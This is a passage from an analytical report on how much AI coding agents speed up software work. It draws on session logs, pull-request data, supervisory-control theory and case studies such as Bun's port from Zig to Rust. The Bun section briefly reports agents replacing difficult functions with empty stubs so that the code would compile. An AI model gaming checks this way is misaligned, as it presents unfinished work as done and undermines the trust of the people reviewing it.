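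A speed-up on one task also doesn't carry over to a whole job, because people change what they do when they get better tools. METR (2026) argues that the gain in the value of someone's work should lie between the speed-up on the tasks they did before AI and the speed-up on the tasks they do now. Suppose someone used to spend four hours a day planning and four coding, and AI makes coding four times faster but does nothing for planning. The old day's work would now take five hours, a 1.6-fold speed-up. If the person switches to two hours of planning and six of coding, the new day's work would have taken 26 hours without AI, a 3.25-fold speed-up. Fixing the task in an experiment stops participants from switching to different work, but the result then depends heavily on which task the researchers choose. Optimising a script may be unusually favourable to AI, since an agent can test each change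 by running the script and timing it.

Neither experiment counted the time colleagues would later spend on the code. Chen and colleagues checked whether each solution met the task's specification, and the pilot's goal was a shorter running time, but a colleague could still reject code that met either standard. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would refuse to merge roughly half of the changes by recent agents that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real software problems. If the participants' code was similar, extra work for reviewers would offset some of the minutes the participants saved.

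## What session logs show about time spent directing agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves a transcript of each session that shows what the user typed and when, and what the agent did in response. Researchers can use these transcripts to estimate how much time people spend on work they chose themselves. METR tried this with 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026.

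### From transcripts to a time savings factor

METR calculated a daily time savings factor for each person, which is the estimated time the day's tasks would have taken without AI divided by the time the person spent on them with AI. The ratio comes from Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), in which Claude estimated both times for 100,000 chats. On average, it estimated that the tasks would take about 90 minutes without AI and about 80% less time with it, a time savings factor of about five. METR also used a model to estimate the time without AI, but took the human time from the logs.

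The paper divided the day into ten-minute windows and added up those in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person typed in several sessions during it.

To estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, GPT-4o first summarised what the agent did between the user's messages, keeping the code changes in full. GPT-5 then read the shortened transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful output. GPT-5 was instructed not to count work the user rejected or abandoned, setting up the agent, or fixing trivial bugs the agent had introduced.

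Here is an invented morning.

| Time | What the engineer does | Minutes counted |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:10 | Asks one session to fix a bug and another to build a dashboard | 10 |
| 9:10–9:20 | Answers a question about the dashboard | 10 |
| 9:50–10:00 | Types a correction to the bug fix | 10 |
| 10:00–10:30 | Reads the new code without typing | 0 |
| 10:30–10:40 | Accepts the bug fix and the dashboard | 10 |
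| 11:00–11:10 | Asks a third session to rewrite a script | 10 |
| 11:20–11:30 | Rejects the new script and gives up on it | 10 |

The human time is 60 minutes. Suppose the model estimates that the bug fix would take 90 minutes by hand and the dashboard 210. The script adds nothing to the estimated time because the engineer rejected it, but the 20 minutes spent on it still count as human time. The time savings factor is (90 + 210)/60 = 5.

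If the engineer later spends an hour rewriting the script by hand, that hour isn't counted. The engineer would have needed it with or without AI, so adding it to both the numerator and denominator gives 360/120, and the factor falls to 3.

### Results for seven people

| Staff member | Time savings factor | Hours a day using Claude Code | Average number of main agents running |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6 | 11.3 | 2.32 |
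| B | 6.3 | 4.1 | 1.52 |
| C | 5.1 | 3.9 | 1.40 |
| D | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.17 |
| E | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.19 |
| F | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.26 |
| G | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.05 |

METR puts the factors between about 1.5 and 13, allowing for day-to-day variation. The last column shows each person's concurrency, which is the average number of agents running at once while at least one was active. It excludes subagents, which a main agent can start to do part of its task.

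People who ran more agents at once had higher time-savings factors. Staff member A wrote detailed plans so that agents could sometimes work alone for one to three hours while A started others. But seven people are too few to show that running more agents caused the savings. The extra tasks may also have been less valuable than the ones A would have done with a single agent.

To check the model's estimates, METR compared them with 34 made by people. Four staff members estimated the time for 26 of their own sessions, and one estimated another eight from the resulting pull requests and issues. The model ranked the tasks well, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. Its estimates were usually higher than the human ones, and on average within a factor of two to three of them. With errors of that size, the estimates can distinguish a factor of 1 from a factor of 10, but probably not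 3 from 5.

Several staff members also estimated, at the end of the day or the next morning, how many times faster Claude Code had made the work they did with it that day. All their estimates were lower than those from the logs, and most were below the 90% confidence interval. METR's staff may be unusually cautious, but developers in its first trial overestimated how much AI helped them, so estimates that are higher than people's own guesses are probably too high.

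### Why the factor is a soft upper bound

METR treats each factor as a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive the person became. The largest problem is probably task substitution. In the invented morning, the dashboard accounts for 210 of the 300 minutes the work would have taken without AI. If the engineer would never have built it by hand, AI didn't save those 210 minutes.

Work that people would not have done without AI was common in the real data too. Of the eight pull requests that one staff member assessed, 3.5 were work of this kind, and they made up about 47% of the estimated time. In a survey of Anthropic's own staff, it made up 27% of the work done with Claude.

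A "Cadillac task" is METR's term for a task that people do only because AI has made it easy, and that adds much less value than the time saved would suggest. METR researcher Kwa (2026) gives examples from METR, including building a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.

Such work still has some value. Suppose someone spends ten minutes getting an agent to build a tool that would take 250 minutes by hand. If they choose sensibly, the tool is worth at least as much to them as ten minutes of their usual coding, which is a twenty-fifth of the 250 minutes counted in the time savings factor. Kwa uses this reasoning to set a minimum value for barely useful code, but notes that people may write code with AI because it is fun.

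Task substitution also affects the fivefold time saving in Anthropic's study of chats. Someone may get a paragraph translated five times faster with Claude, but that does not make all of a professional translator's work five times faster. METR therefore thinks Anthropic's estimate of a 17% economy-wide productivity gain, derived from such figures, is probably too high.

People also tend to give an agent the tasks they expect it to help with, so a high factor on those tasks doesn't apply to the rest of the day. If a researcher spends four hours coding with a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings, the day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI instead of eight, a factor of 2.5.

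Another reason is that people tend to specialise. The model estimates how long an experienced engineer would take, but someone who has worked on the same part of a project for years may be much faster. If the engineer in the example could have fixed the bug in 60 minutes instead of 90, the factor would be 4.5.

The factor is also too high when the engineer reads without typing, because that time isn't counted. Counting the half hour of reading raises the engineer's time to 90 minutes and lowers the factor from 5 to 3.3. The windows also cause the opposite error, because a message that takes ten seconds to type counts as ten minutes of human time.

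Reading time the logs missed probably makes little difference to the factor for A, the heaviest user. A's 11.3 hours a day already include any reading done in the same windows as typing. Another hour a day would lower A's factor only from 11.6 to about 10.7, but would lower G's from 2.1 to about 1.2.

Reading time that the logs miss can matter far more for single tasks. In A's most extreme session, two messages led the agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification, which the model estimated as 785 minutes of work. The factor was 196, which implies about four minutes of human time. Reading the evaluation carefully would take longer than that.

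Together, these corrections can remove the whole saving. If the engineer would have fixed the bug in an hour and never built the dashboard, 90 minutes of attention replaced 60 minutes of work. Whether that was a good use of the morning then depends on how useful the dashboard is.

This upper bound is approximate because some errors could make it too low. For instance, the logs cover only Claude Code, so someone who saves even more time with AI on other work could have a higher overall gain. METR thinks this is unlikely for the seven people it studied.

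### Days with more than 24 hours of work

Epoch AI, a research group, applied a similar method to finished code. It examined 7,524 pull requests merged into the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between April 2025 and June 2026, and focused on 41 core contributors. Three language models estimated how long each pull request would take an experienced engineer working alone without AI, and Epoch used the middle estimate. It then divided those hours evenly among the days on which the contributor had saved changes, and added up each person's hours for each day.

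The share of these working days that contained more than 24 hours of estimated work rose from 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The share with at least 12 hours rose from 7.1% to 25.1%. Epoch's headline comparison starts a quarter earlier, at 2%, but that figure is based on only 101 working days, about two of which were above the 24-hour threshold.

A day with more than 24 hours of estimated work suggests that AI saved time, since nobody could do that much by hand. It isn't proof, because the estimates are rough and the work may have been spread over several days. For the typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Someone who worked on a change all week but saved it only on Friday would appear to have done it all that day.

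Epoch told the models to estimate the time needed to produce the exact change that was merged, so needlessly long code can count as extra work. The rising share might partly reflect longer code, as well as contributors doing more work.

Epoch AI describes its result as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The data also don't include how long the engineers worked, so they provide the numerator of METR's ratio but not the denominator. A contributor who spent 14 hours directing agents looks the same as one who did the same work in two.

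Kwa tries to estimate how much a rise in code output increases the value of research. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped only with that, the value of their output would rise by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This calculation uses a standard economic model in which code and other work are equally important and can partly replace each other.

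Kwa's central estimate is lower, about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. If AI-written code also needs about 1.8 times as many lines to do the same thing, the gain falls to around 2. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions, and the calculation assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly between coding and other work.

### Who decides, and how often people step in

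Other collections of logs cover far more people than METR's, but they describe how people direct agents and don't estimate how long it takes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, using Claude to classify the decisions in each session. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

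A typical session had about four turns, where a turn is one message from the user and the work the agent does in response. The agent averaged about ten actions and 2,400 words of output per turn. Reading all of that would take ten minutes at 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for prose. Users presumably skim or skip much of the output, but the logs don't record how much.

The same study reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. According to a footnote, this figure counts the hours when the agent was running, so it doesn't measure human time.

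People who knew more about the subject of their task got more work from each message. Claude took about 12 actions and wrote 3,200 words per user message in sessions it rated as expert, compared with 5 actions and 600 words in sessions it rated as novice. Expert users therefore need fewer messages for a given amount of work, but they have more to check after each one.

Sessions rated intermediate or above also ended in verified success 28 to 33% of the time, against 15% for novices. Verified success requires evidence such as passing tests. The comparison accounts for the type and estimated value of the task, but Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went smoothly might make the user look more expert.

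Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds per turn before stopping. With turns that short, a user who stays at the keyboard will usually type something every few minutes, so METR's ten-minute windows should capture most of the time the user spends reading. The windows are more likely to miss reading that follows a long turn. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

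*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent comparison, using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds, and one in a thousand lasted at least 55 minutes.

Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this pattern to people no longer approving each step and instead watching for problems. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction, and people who found the tool unhelpful may have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions.

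Users may approve each step without much attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97% of requests to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. It also reports that since August 2026, Claude Code no longer asks for approval of each action by default on most subscriptions.

People interrupted the agent most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). When the agent stopped to consult the user, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Better initial instructions might avoid some of these exchanges, but they also take time to write.

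Anthropic reports that Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted more often, in 3.5 to 5.2% of turns, while the agent asked for clarification in about 3%. Open-source developers who publish their sessions may work differently from other Claude Code users, and the studies may have classified questions differently.

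Interruptions are a small part of the correcting people do. In the Baumann data, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts once the agent had finished, by asking for a correction, reporting a failure or rejecting the result. Each time, the user had to notice a problem and describe it. Only 59% of the agents' code ended up in users' saved changes, so people probably also spent time reading code that they or the agent later discarded.

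Some evidence suggests that people need to step in less often as the tools improve. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell 39%, from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Supervision time may have fallen by less, since the remaining interventions may have been the longest ones.

### What people say the time is worth

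Logs also cannot measure the value of the finished work. METR surveyed 349 technical workers about both value and speed from February to April 2026. The respondents included 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. They reported a threefold gain in speed and a gain in value of 1.4 to 2 times. The value figure is a range because METR asked about value in three ways.

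Both answers can be correct. In an example from METR, an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents, which take an hour each, and pull requests, which take five. AI cuts the time for a pull request to one hour. The engineer still spends half the day on each, but now finishes four pull requests instead of 0.8. The new day's work would take 24 hours without AI, so the speed-up is threefold. But if documents and pull requests are worth most in combination, so that the day's value is the square root of the product of their numbers, that value grows by a factor of only 2.2.

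METR had expected an even larger gap between speed and value. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. The week's work then looks 3.9 times faster, even if AI didn't speed up the other nine tenths and the website has little value.

The value figures are also uncertain. People estimated how long they would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, and what fraction of the value they could have produced without it in the same time. The two answers should have matched but did not. People also recalled a median gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, although developers in METR's first trial, which ran at about that time, took longer with AI.

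Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer. METR examined seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public results of the AI-assisted work for only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

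## One engineer supervising many agents at once

The heaviest user in METR's logs ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by the programmer Jarred Sumner, describes how he had about 64 running at peak in May 2026 while translating a large program into another language. How many agents one person can usefully supervise depends mostly on how long each agent can work alone and how much attention it then needs. Researchers studying people who controlled several robots worked out the basic arithmetic of this more than 20 years ago.

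### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined fan-out as the number of robots a person can operate effectively at once. If U is the time an agent runs unattended and A is the attention it then needs, the formula is

fan-out = (U + A)/A.

For a coding agent, the attention time A includes reading the result, deciding what should happen next and writing the next instruction. If each agent runs for 30 minutes and then needs 6 minutes of attention, the fan-out, or number of agents one engineer can supervise, is (30 + 6)/6 = 6. Dealing with the other five agents takes 30 minutes, by which time the first has finished again. If each result needs 15 minutes of attention, the fan-out falls to (30 + 15)/15 = 3.

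Adding more agents than one person can keep up with doesn't raise output. If each result takes 15 minutes of the person's attention, one agent produces 1.3 results an hour, two produce 2.7 and three produce 4. Four results fill the person's hour, so a fourth agent adds nothing. With six agents, the person still clears four results an hour, but each result waits 45 minutes for review. Surplus agents can lower output if they keep interrupting the person.

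A high fan-out isn't always good. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lets people ignore it for longer. If an agent takes 60 minutes to do work that used to take 30, and still needs 15 minutes of attention, the fan-out rises from 3 to 5, but the person gets no more results than before. Longer instructions can also reduce fan-out. If a detailed plan lets an agent run for 60 minutes instead of 30 but raises the attention it needs from 6 minutes to 15, the fan-out drops from 6 to 5. The plan is worthwhile only if the agent gets much more done in the 60-minute run.

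### Switching, waiting and strain

Olsen and Goodrich divided attention into four parts: choosing which robot to help, regaining context on its situation, planning what it should do, and giving it instructions. They thought regaining context was "probably the largest contributor to an upper bound on fan-out".

Switching between agents reduces output most when checks are short. If a person needs five minutes to remember what an agent was doing, a 15-minute check becomes 20 minutes, and output falls from four results an hour to three. A 6-minute check becomes 11 minutes, which cuts output from ten results an hour to about 5.5 and the fan-out from 6 to 3.7.

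*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) reported experiments in which people steered simulated robots through mazes to find ten targets. Each person had 18 robots but kept an average of only 1.5 going when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a way around. In mazes with fewer obstacles, the average for robots that could plan rose to 9.1.

Olsen and Wood also found some evidence that effort grows with the number of robots. With one type of robot, each interaction took about 40% more effort when people kept 4.4 robots going than when they kept 1.6 going. They attributed this to monitoring and switching. But they calculated effort from the fan-out formula instead of timing it, and the simplest robots did not show the same pattern.

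Tests of a robot on its own poorly predicted how long people would leave it unattended. Users stepped in early to keep robots out of dead ends, or gave them shorter goals because they did not trust them with longer ones. Similarly, a user who has seen a coding agent go wrong may give it much shorter runs, even if it can run for hours.

The basic formula also assumes that agents finish at convenient times. In practice, several may finish together, and at other times the person may have nothing to do. The table shows what happens if running times average 30 minutes, attention times average 6 minutes, and both follow exponential distributions.

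| Agents | Results an hour | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait for attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.0 | 60% | 4 minutes |
| 5 | 7.2 | 72% | 6 minutes |
| 6 | 8.1 | 81% | 9 minutes |
| 10 | 9.8 | 98% | 25 minutes |

Six agents now produce about eight results an hour instead of ten. Going from six agents to ten recovers most of the difference, but nearly triples the wait and leaves the person almost no time to rest. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, four or five agents would be better here than six.

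Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. When two drones needed help at once, the second waited an average of 35 seconds, but a drone waited an average of 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed it needed help. Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting, and their share was larger in the busier session.

They added waiting time, W, to the formula, which became U/(A + W) + 1. An average wait of four minutes reduces the fan-out in the first example from 6 to 4. In the busier drone sessions, including waiting time lowered the estimated number of drones a person could manage by 36 to 67%, depending on the software. The estimate fell least with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Other software warned operators about busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes,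 but people using it became fixated on improving the schedule and missed problems that needed immediate attention. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

Notifications should help more with coding agents than with drones, since most coding agents can safely wait after they finish. But the engineer won't get a notification when an agent misunderstands the task and keeps running.

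There is less direct evidence about the strain of supervising several coding agents. The participants who found OpenHands less demanding than Copilot each supervised only one agent. Anthropic did not report whether Claude Code users approve actions more readily when they run several agents, and METR's logs did not measure fatigue or errors.

Olsen and Wood thought supervising several robots was clearly more demanding than supervising one. Some of their paid participants made little effort to keep many robots busy, although the researchers judged from the videotapes that they could have. Fan-out rose considerably once the researchers introduced races with cash prizes. They did not measure fatigue, but their observation suggests that people can manage more agents in a short, motivated burst than they would choose to in ordinary work.

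### Porting Bun in 11 days

Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Sumner, wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. Sumner works for Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025, and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The account is first-hand and comes from an employee of the company that sells the model, but it includes a detailed record of the work.

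The agents worked in about 50 automated loops over the 11 days. In a typical loop, one agent wrote code, two others looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the change, not the writing agent's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled without errors but would have freed the same memory twice.

| Stage | What the agents did | What Sumner did |
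|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Wrote a translation guide and worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory | Discussed the guide with Claude for about three hours and read over both documents |
| Translation | Translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448 | Changed the instructions when agents began to undo each other's work |
| Compiling | Fixed about 16,000 compiler errors | Added a rule against workarounds after agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones |
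| Testing | Fixed failures in 972 test files | Checked that the tests were running and that none had been skipped |
| Merging | Cleaned up and removed duplicate code | Tried out commands by hand and merged the change |

Sumner mostly supervised the loops rather than the individual agents, of which there were 64 at peak, in four groups of 16. Spending six minutes on each agent in turn would have left each one running alone for more than six hours. When something went wrong, Sumner usually had Claude change a loop's instructions instead of correcting the code by hand, so one intervention could affect many agents. The rule against workarounds took one edit, and the problem had stopped a few hours later.

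Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output for problems and adjusting the loops. Sumner checked whether the reviewing agents were catching differences between the two versions, and compared "a lot of the code" side by side, but could not have read all the code in that time. The merged change added 1,009,272 lines, an average of 64 a minute over the 11 days. At 500 lines an hour, reading them once would take more than 2,000 hours, about a working year.

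The only human time Sumner reports is the three hours of preparation, but even without sleep, one person could have spent at most 264 hours on the project in 11 days. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the work by hand, or roughly 6,000 hours. By that estimate, the time savings factor up to the merge is at least 23, and about 45 if Sumner worked 12 hours a day.

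The estimate for doing the rewrite by hand could be too low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how such projects overrun because people keep adding features to the old version and then have to add them to the new one too. A rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years. An 11-day rewrite avoids most of this extra work.

But Sumner says that the team would never have done the rewrite by hand. Without AI, they would have kept fixing the bugs one at a time. The port therefore partly replaced that bug fixing, and the 6,000 hours measure how much work the agents did, not how much time the team saved. The time saved depends on how many hours the team would have spent on bugs that the new version prevents.

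By 8 July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. Most came from code that looked the same in Zig and Rust but behaved differently. In one case, a step needed to update web pages during development was inside a check that Rust leaves out of the version users receive. The updates therefore worked in the developers' test version but failed for some users.

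In another case, an agent wrote a temporary value, with a comment that a later phase would replace it. The value stayed in the code and cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, too few for some real projects. Neither the reviewing agents nor the tests caught the error. A person reading that file might have noticed the comment.

The number of regressions may have grown since Sumner published it, because the Rust version was then available to Bun's users only as a preview. Claude Code had been using it since June, however, which Willison (2026) confirmed by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside a copy of Claude Code.

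The team also dealt with the findings of 11 rounds of AI security review, and people reviewed about 15 pull requests from automated testing with random input. Sumner doesn't say how long any of this took. Still, if the 6,000-hour estimate is right, the port would have needed as much human time as a rewrite by hand only if each of the 19 regressions had taken about 300 hours to fix.

### Rebuilding the Copilot runtime

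GitHub moved the program that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust more gradually. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review. A connecting layer let the old and new parts work together, so GitHub could keep releasing new versions.

Sumner had rejected a gradual rewrite of Bun because it requires temporary code to join the two languages. But a gradual rewrite lets people review one part at a time, and if a release goes wrong, they have less new code to search for the cause. At Bun, by contrast, none of the code worked when the agents finished the first translation.

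In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, a first-hand account of the project, Toub (2026) reports that the result was 800,000 lines and that a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before agents. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub's estimate that it would have taken "a whole team of developers a year or two". Instead, a single developer did most of it in a few months while the rest of the team kept adding features.

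Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that headlines credited the migration to one engineer and $120,000 worth of AI use. At 40 hours a week, one engineer would have spent about 580 hours over the migration's 14.5 weeks. If the "whole team" means five people, doing the work by hand would have taken an estimated 10,000 to 20,000 hours, or 17 to 34 times as many.

This leaves out the reviewers' time. The pull requests must have averaged more than 6,000 lines each to total 800,000. At 500 lines an hour, reading everything once would take 1,600 hours, nearly three times what the main engineer could have worked in normal weeks. So either the reviewers read selectively and relied on the tests for the rest, or reviewing took more human time than directing the agents. Including 1,600 hours of review would lower the factor to between about 5 and 9, still a large saving.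 As with Bun, though, the team would probably not have done this work without AI.

### Why a working original makes checking cheap

In both projects, the agents had a working program to copy. For almost any input, the right behaviour was whatever the old version did, so nobody had to decide it again. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript and could run unchanged on the new version. On one Linux system, they made nearly 1.4 million checks. An agent could read each failure, try a fix and run the test again without asking Sumner. In the fan-out formula, this lengthens U and shortens A.

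The 11 days don't include the time Sumner's team had already spent writing the tests. A team with few tests would have to write them first or compare the two versions in some other way. Tests also cover only what someone thought to check, which is how the 19 regressions got through.

A benchmark can replace some of this checking. In *From Translation to Superset*, Wang and Sengupta (2026) used an AI model to translate OpenAI's Codex coding agent from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python. They used scores on public tests of coding agents to guide repeated improvements. These scores measure whether the new program completes tasks as well as the old one, but not whether every feature still behaves the same way.

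Most programming adds or changes behaviour, so there is no earlier version to check the new code against. Someone has to decide what the program should do and whether the result is good enough. OpenAI describes a project in which three engineers directed Codex to build a product from an empty repository. In five months they merged about 1,500 pull requests and produced about a million lines of code, roughly the number that the Bun port added in 11 days with one engineer. The new product took about 40 times as many person-days. Part of the difference is probably due to the models, since OpenAI's project began with the older GPT-5, but its engineers also had to work out what to build.

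Those engineers merged an average of 3.5 pull requests each per day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves at most 137 minutes of human time per pull request, including planning, directing the agent and checking its work. The true figure could be much lower, because OpenAI's numbers are only enough to calculate an upper limit.

Maintaining an existing program is closer to most developers' work. Microsoft reports that a Copilot agent opened 878 pull requests over ten months in the main repository of .NET, its software development platform. The team merged 535 of them (about 61%), which added 95,000 lines. Reviewers can learn from the old code what has to keep working, but not whether a new feature or a bug fix is right. The team presumably also spent time on many of the 343 pull requests it didn't merge, and a count of merged code doesn't include that time.

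## A software company that set out to double its pull requests

A lone engineer like Sumner can decide how much of the agents' code to read, but in a larger company, one developer's extra output gives coworkers more to read. A study by He and colleagues examined this at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told several hundred staff to use AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months, and chose merged pull requests per engineer per month as the measure.

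The company shared its records but took no part in the analysis. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers mainly used Cursor at first, then Claude Code, with no cap on spending. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per active developer. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

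In early 2025, active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026, the tenth month after the order, they opened an average of 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The share that were merged barely changed. He and colleagues regard this as close to a best case, since the company was young, keen on AI and willing to pay for it.

### How much of the doubling came from AI

He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using staggered difference-in-differences. A plain comparison of users with non-users would have credited AI with a difference that already existed, because the developers who took up AI first were already opening far more pull requests than their colleagues. Of the 564 developers with at least three active months, 451 adopted an AI tool at some point. The other 113 never did, according to the tools' logs, and their output helps estimate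 how the adopters' output would have changed without AI.

The stricter version of their model is

log(pull requests) = developer + month + β₁·Adopted + β₂·log(1 + L).

The developer term is the person's usual level, and the month term covers anything that raised or lowered everyone's output that month. Adopted is 1 in months when the person uses AI, and L is the number of AI-written lines the person had accumulated by the end of the previous month.

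The estimate for β₁ is 0.11, so output rose by about 12% at adoption (e^0.11 ≈ 1.12). The estimate for β₂ is 0.025. At the level of use developers had reached by April 2026, the two terms add up to 0.38, which means output was 1.46 times what it would have been without AI. A developer who would have opened 20 pull requests a month without AI would open about 22 on adopting it and 29 at the April 2026 level of use.

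These figures imply that a typical developer had accumulated roughly 50,000 AI-written lines. Because the model uses a logarithm, the first 1,000 of those lines account for nearly two thirds of the estimated gain from accumulated use, but the data may not follow that pattern closely. When He and colleagues measured the effect by time since adoption, with looser controls, it was 1.51-fold after three months, 1.55-fold after six and 1.99-fold after nine. The nine-month figure covers only early adopters, because the records ended before anyone who adopted AI after July 2025 had reached nine months.

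The link between accumulated use and output is also weaker evidence than the jump at adoption. People who finish more work with AI accumulate more AI-written lines, so high output could cause heavy use as well as result from it.

The gap between 1.46 and 2.09 is growth that the month terms absorb because it also occurred among people not recorded as AI users. Some of it may still be due to AI, since 36 of the 113 developers who never appeared in the tools' logs had opened at least one pull request labelled as AI-authored.

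Other methods give smaller effects. A model with a single step at adoption and no term for accumulated use gives 42% with a simple control for the period after the order, and 22% with a separate control for each month. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted give 18% and 14%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. That may be right, but few people were left for comparison. From March 2026, only 36 developers had even one month without recorded AI use. The doubling is a simple count, but how much of it AI caused is much less certain.

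Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories started in 2022 or later, but by 12% in older ones, and the 12% is not statistically distinguishable from zero. METR's first trial found that AI slowed work in large projects that were about ten years old on average, so both studies suggest that AI helps less in old code.

### Smaller pieces or longer hours

Developers can hit a target like this in ways that don't help, most easily by splitting each change into several small ones. That alone would have left the number of lines they changed each month the same and made the average pull request smaller. But lines changed per developer rose from 5,246 to 12,505 a month, and files changed roughly doubled. A typical pull request grew from about 120 lines to about 195, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%.

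This is good evidence against the work simply being split into smaller pull requests, but not against the code being padded with extra lines. Kwa considered the possibility that AI-written code needs 1.8 times as many lines to do the same job. If so, a 2.4-fold rise in lines amounts to only about 1.3 times as much working software.

He and colleagues could not count finished features or fixed bugs directly, so they sorted pull requests by their titles and branch names. They estimate that, at the April 2026 level of use, developers opened 2.1 times as many pull requests for new features, 2.6 times as many for bug fixes, and 1.8 times as many overall. So the extra output was not mostly routine maintenance. But a third of the titles fitted no category, and AI tools write more consistent titles than people do, which makes their pull requests easier to classify.

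Developers might also have worked somewhat longer, judging by their timestamps. After adopting AI, they were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The time between the first and last recorded event of the day grew by about 40 minutes.

Even these modest changes are probably overestimated, because every extra pull request adds a timestamp. Suppose someone works eight hours and leaves three timestamps at random moments. The first and last will be four hours apart on average. With six timestamps, they will be 5.7 hours apart on average, even though the person still worked eight hours.

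Most of the rise came from developers producing more pull requests per active day, 2.5 instead of 1.4. Extra active days account for at most about a third of the jump at adoption and a fifth of the total gain at the April 2026 level of use. In an eight-hour day, a developer could spend at most 5.7 hours on each pull request at the earlier rate and 3.2 hours at the later one. The true figures must be lower, since the day also includes meetings and reviewing other people's code.

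### Why a review queue grows abruptly

The company was also growing, so its total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, and each had roughly twice as many pull requests to review. Judging by total pull requests and the average per developer, the number of developers grew about 1.5-fold too, so the ratio of reviewers to developers stayed about the same.

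Doubling the number of incoming changes can much more than double the time it takes to get one reviewed. Suppose a team can review an average of 10 changes a day, changes arrive at random times, and some take much longer to review than others. In the simplest queueing model, where review times follow an exponential distribution, the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is 1/(10 − a) days, where a is the average number of changes that arrive each day.

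| Changes arriving a day | Average time in review | Average number in review or waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 7 | 0.33 days | 2.3 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 11 | No limit | Grows by about 1 a day |

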